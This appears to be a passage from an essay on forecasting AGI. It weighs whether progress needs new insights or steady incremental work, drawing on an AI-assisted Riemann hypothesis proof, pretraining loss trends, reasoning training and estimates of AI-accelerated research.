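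#### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The timeline in Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, covers 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge began with a simplified problem, where he saw how to combine two quite different ideas, one of them new. He then looked for a setting in which the combination might work for the real problem.

The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. A substitute came from the toy problem. It is a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some of the missing multiplicity. Claude proposed using about √*X*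 lifts for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge thought other mathematicians would find this astonishing. He writes that he set the direction, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The full argument runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and did not publish the pages themselves. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as Lean's standard library states it, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs.

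On this account, the proof needed at least one real idea and then a huge amount of work. It is too early to say how many ideas it contains. Specialists told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that Alpöge's outline made no sense to them, and one took it seriously only because of the Lean code. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new results by how well people had digested them and puts this one last. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett, 2026).

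The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people understanding and that this one does not. Their objection concerns insight in the everyday sense, but a proof can contain an insight in the forecaster's sense before any human has understood it. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that proving it would take a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. They were right if the proof rests on one large idea, but if it consists of thousands of small ones, the problem was closer to grind than they expected.

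#### The human share

People disagree about how much credit Alpöge deserves. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate him and do not mention Claude. Quanta Magazine's columnist, Konstantin Kakaes, thinks this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, says credit should always go to humans. Anthropic has listed Claude as the author of other papers.

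Much of this is about what authorship means, but the answer also affects forecasts. If such proofs need an expert like Alpöge to choose the direction, the supply of experts will limit how many appear. If AI could have chosen the direction too, the limit is computing power, which companies can buy. Alpöge's account, the only detailed one so far, suggests that the work needed an expert's direction at the start, but that AI could have chosen the direction by the end.

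Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. It is unfinished, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it has many problems. If he can repair it, people were close to a proof in 2026 even without AI, and AI affected the date of the proof less than it now appears.

#### What one proof can show

The proof's date surprised almost everyone who had predicted one. The total wait was still ordinary by the conjecture data, since a half-life of 117 years implies that about 37% of conjectures should remain open for at least 167 years. The surprise alone therefore does not refute that data, and one event does not refute a 10% forecast either.

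The other results of 2026 are better evidence that the rate of discovery changed. Williams recounts that OpenAI's AI settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, in September. In October the company released 706 significant results at once. If mathematicians solved 0.6% of open problems a year, they would need about 120,000 open problems to expect 706 solutions in a year. Most of the 706 are surely less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia, and so perhaps easier, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Past waiting times measured how fast people found proofs with the methods they had, so those times misled forecasters once AI changed the methods.

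A forecaster can estimate the rate of discovery without knowing what the discoveries will be, but only while people keep searching in the same way. A new way of searching is itself a discovery, and forecasters cannot use the waiting times between past discoveries to predict when one will come. Popper's argument therefore applies to rates of discovery too.

Some people responded that the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares accepts this explanation but adds that far more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than expected. The hypothesis was precisely stated and had been studied for more than 150 years. If experts misjudged its difficulty, their judgment of how hard AGI's missing ideas are deserves even less trust. Soares's point is only a possibility, though,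 because a computer can check a proof far more easily than it can check most ideas about AI.

### P versus NP

Armstrong and Sotala's other example, P versus NP, is still open. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, polled his colleagues about it in 2002, 2012 and 2019, asking among other things when it would be settled. In the first poll, answers ranged from within the decade to never, and Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the analysis of algorithms, guessed either 2048 or 4096.

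Forecasts are now changing fast. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that a real-money market gave P versus NP, a problem open since 1971, more than a 50% chance of being resolved before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. For the same period of about thirteen months, the conjecture data imply less than 1% and Lindy's law implies 2%. Mowshowitz calls the market's jump an overreaction, though he thinks the earlier 5% was too low. Traders have good reason to reject the historical rate, but they have only a few months of results from which to estimate a new one, and nearly all of those results are on problems that AI companies chose to announce after solving them.

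## Whether AGI still needs breakthroughs

AI researchers disagree about whether AGI needs another breakthrough, and those who think it does have different ones in mind. This is unlike P versus NP, where mathematicians agree that the problem is open and agree on what would settle it.

In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Someone could share that doubt while expecting AGI to come either from hundreds of modest improvements to language models or from a completely new theory of learning. The result therefore doesn't show whether AGI needs a new insight, though people often cite it as evidence that one is missing. The survey also predates the AI results of 2026.

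### What might be missing

LeCun and Marcus look for the missing idea in the design of AI systems, and Deutsch looks for it in philosophy.

A more specific argument for breakthroughs is that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a general learning method that language models lack. People invented farming, science and computers with a brain that evolved before any of these existed. Someone who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot usually improves within hours, without specially prepared training data. On this view, AI companies make up for the missing method by preparing data and practice problems for one skill after another. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the cortex does, but nobody has turned one into a program with similar abilities.

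The brain shows that a physical system can learn this way, but AGI might match human performance by a less efficient method.

Another argument for breakthroughs is that current models are poorly suited to long projects. Most language models stop learning when their training ends, so anything a model discovers on the job has to fit into the text it is working with. Someone who has run a company for ten years knows thousands of connected facts about its customers, staff and past mistakes, few of which are written down. On this view, more training lets models handle somewhat longer tasks but never gives them a general ability to stay on course, and skills learned on problems with checkable answers don't carry over to other work. The rapid growth in task lengths in METR's trend counts against the claim about staying on course, but it is much weaker evidence on whether skills carry over, because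 METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers.

Neither argument implies that AGI is far away. Some people who hold these views think only a few ideas are missing and guess that finding them will take five to fifteen years.

### The case for continuing

Researchers at the leading companies tend to emphasise what already works. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI's many methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simpler process: training a model to predict a very large body of data. Developers call this pretraining and measure its success by the model's loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. If Pachocki is right, developers can get more intelligence by training better predictors, as they have done for years.

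OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pretraining has not levelled off.

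The data contradict the view that pretraining had stalled. They don't show that incremental work is enough, because the curve plots loss against date, not computing power. OpenAI could have achieved the drop with larger training runs, a new method or both. Pachocki seems to expect new methods to matter. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Measured capabilities have also not sped up as much as the fall in loss, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, and researchers don't agree on why.

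Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and said that AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra, according to the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space. The model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI into unfamiliar games without instructions. But Epoch AI tried it on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the highest average score, 65% on a scale based on what Epoch expects of people. A machine with roughly human abilities in all areas should do better than that, so Brockman's announcement looks premature.

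### What recent progress consisted of

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to algorithmic progress. If so, computing power alone does not explain the improvement, which weakens one argument for grind. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has access to data that outsiders have to estimate. According to Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more.

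In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers can match today's model next year with a sixth of the computation. Such estimates depend on how much of the improvement comes from larger training runs. If outsiders overestimated how fast those runs were growing, they underestimated how much algorithms contributed.

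A sixfold gain could come from fifty changes that each improve efficiency by less than 4%, or from one change that accounts for nearly all of it, so we can't conclude from the gain alone that AI progress now depends on insight. A manager could plan for fifty similar steps almost as for ordinary engineering, because they average out by the 1/√*k* result, but nobody could schedule the single large change.

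There is evidence for both grind and insight. In one example of grind in software, programmers competing to train a small language model as quickly as possible cut the training time by a factor of 15. They used 21 separate innovations, which each sped up training by about 14% on average. The innovations changed nearly every part of the model, and no single one was essential.

At larger scales, replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer seems to have mattered far more than the other changes. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of what they could eventually explain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows as models get larger.

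*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of such a scale-dependent method. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. Some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms therefore depends on having enough computing power to use them. An idea can also seem minor when someone finds it but produce large gains years later.

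Even the transformer was a less sudden breakthrough than this suggests. Its central mechanism, attention, had improved machine translation about three years earlier. The transformer paper combined several ideas, so the number of insights it contained depends on how finely one divides them.

The latest large change is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to teach a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5, which had a better pretraining result, scored 137. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the test settings varied, but the differences between each company's models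 are hard to explain by better prediction.

This one change may account for much of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own capability index grew 90% faster after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the trend by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to its use of AI to do research. Since each company sped up only once, nostalgebraist asks whether the cause was just reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. The data are sparse, and both causes could have contributed.

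The smooth curves that forecasters extrapolate already include the effects of at least two large ideas, the transformer and reasoning training, and would probably have been flatter without them. Recent progress shows that developers can keep improving AI without waiting decades for each idea, but it doesn't show that the remaining ideas are all small.

### Switching to a new approach

Scott Alexander thinks that needing a new idea might hardly delay AGI. In his view, new paradigms have mostly allowed scaling to continue after an older approach stopped turning computing power into better results. On Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that if language models stop improving, the leading companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, one will work, and progress will continue from where it left off. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes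 most of that time to scaling up. Companies now have the computing power to train a promising new design at full size almost at once.

Ray Kurzweil similarly argues that technology in general keeps improving exponentially because, as each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, a new one takes over. Fisher and Severini (2025) use Kurzweil in *Making AI Inevitable* as an example of how disagreements about AGI often come from beliefs about the history of technology rather than from technical facts. Alexander's argument is more modest, but it also relies on a new approach being ready when the old one levels off.

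AGI may need an idea that nobody has proposed yet. If it needs the cortex's learning method, there are already dozens of theories of the cortex, but none has worked so far. Computing power can show which theory is right only if one of them is. Alexander also expects companies not to risk new paradigms while language models keep improving, which would leave the alternatives poorly developed when companies need them.

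His own list of landmarks suggests another problem, because it includes RLHF, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, between the transformer and ChatGPT. During those five years, developers had to discover how to make the new design useful as well as scale it, and they might have to do so again.

Scale-dependent methods help Alexander's case, because a proposal that failed on small models in 2020 might succeed on a large one. But they also mean that companies can't reliably rule out bad proposals by testing them on small models. Suppose a company has 100 proposals, one of which works, and can run four large trials at a time, each lasting three months. It would test 16 a year and take about three years on average to find the one that works. Several companies working separately would be faster, and good judgement about which to try first would help even more.

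Reasoning training is the closest thing to a real test. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit, even though OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked. A year is short by the standards of AGI forecasts, which supports Alexander's view that companies can adopt a known idea quickly. But it is longer than the few months he allows for choosing among unproven ideas.

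### Whether AI can turn insight into grind

AI might also find the missing idea itself. A company could run many thousands of AI researchers at once, each proposing and testing ideas. Buying more computing power could then produce more insights, and the researchers' successes and failures might average out into steady progress, as those of chip engineers did under Moore's law.

People at the leading companies expect something like this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that capabilities may improve faster as AI takes on more research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

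Ideas still need testing, and tests use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, illustrates this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten and the computing power for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5-fold. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls to less than half after accounting for the good reason Anthropic would have had to expand its computing power as its researchers became more productive. Neither estimate of AI's share is a direct measurement, but the need to run experiments clearly limits how much a company gains from more ideas.

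Even a much faster search could also take an unpredictable amount of time. If the hazard rate for finding the missing idea is between 0.5% and 20% a year with human researchers, the median wait is between about 3.5 and 139 years. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, the range becomes four months to 14 years. This earlier, narrower range matters a great deal for planning, but the longest median wait is still forty times the shortest, because searching faster doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how hard the idea is to find.

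The best evidence that AI can produce insights comes from mathematics, especially Claude's part in the Riemann proof. It would be hard to argue after 2026 that AI only recombines what people already know.

Epoch AI found less originality in its own field. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to choose which of its ideas to pursue. This evidence is indirect, because the tasks did not involve trying to invent new kinds of AI. The weaknesses may also be short-lived, since Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, up from the leading score of 65% in October.

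The two sets of results are consistent if the main difference is how easily the work can be checked. Lean can check any proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI can try many approaches and keep whatever passes, but no program can recognise the missing idea for AGI because nobody has stated it.

Some AI research has results that can be checked reliably. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, so they could test each change by timing the script. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Researchers can also measure whether a change lowers loss for the same computing power, so AI could probably take over much of the search for efficiency improvements. If AGI needs only those, work that now takes insight could become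 incremental.

But a search that optimizes a measurable target can miss an important idea. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki says that reasoning in writing doesn't lower a model's perplexity. An automated search that kept only changes that improved pretraining loss would therefore have discarded reasoning training, the most important recent advance. Researchers could add more measures, including tests of reasoning, but they would first need some idea of what was missing. For an ability such as running a company for years, a faithful test might also take years, and adding more AI researchers wouldn't shorten it.
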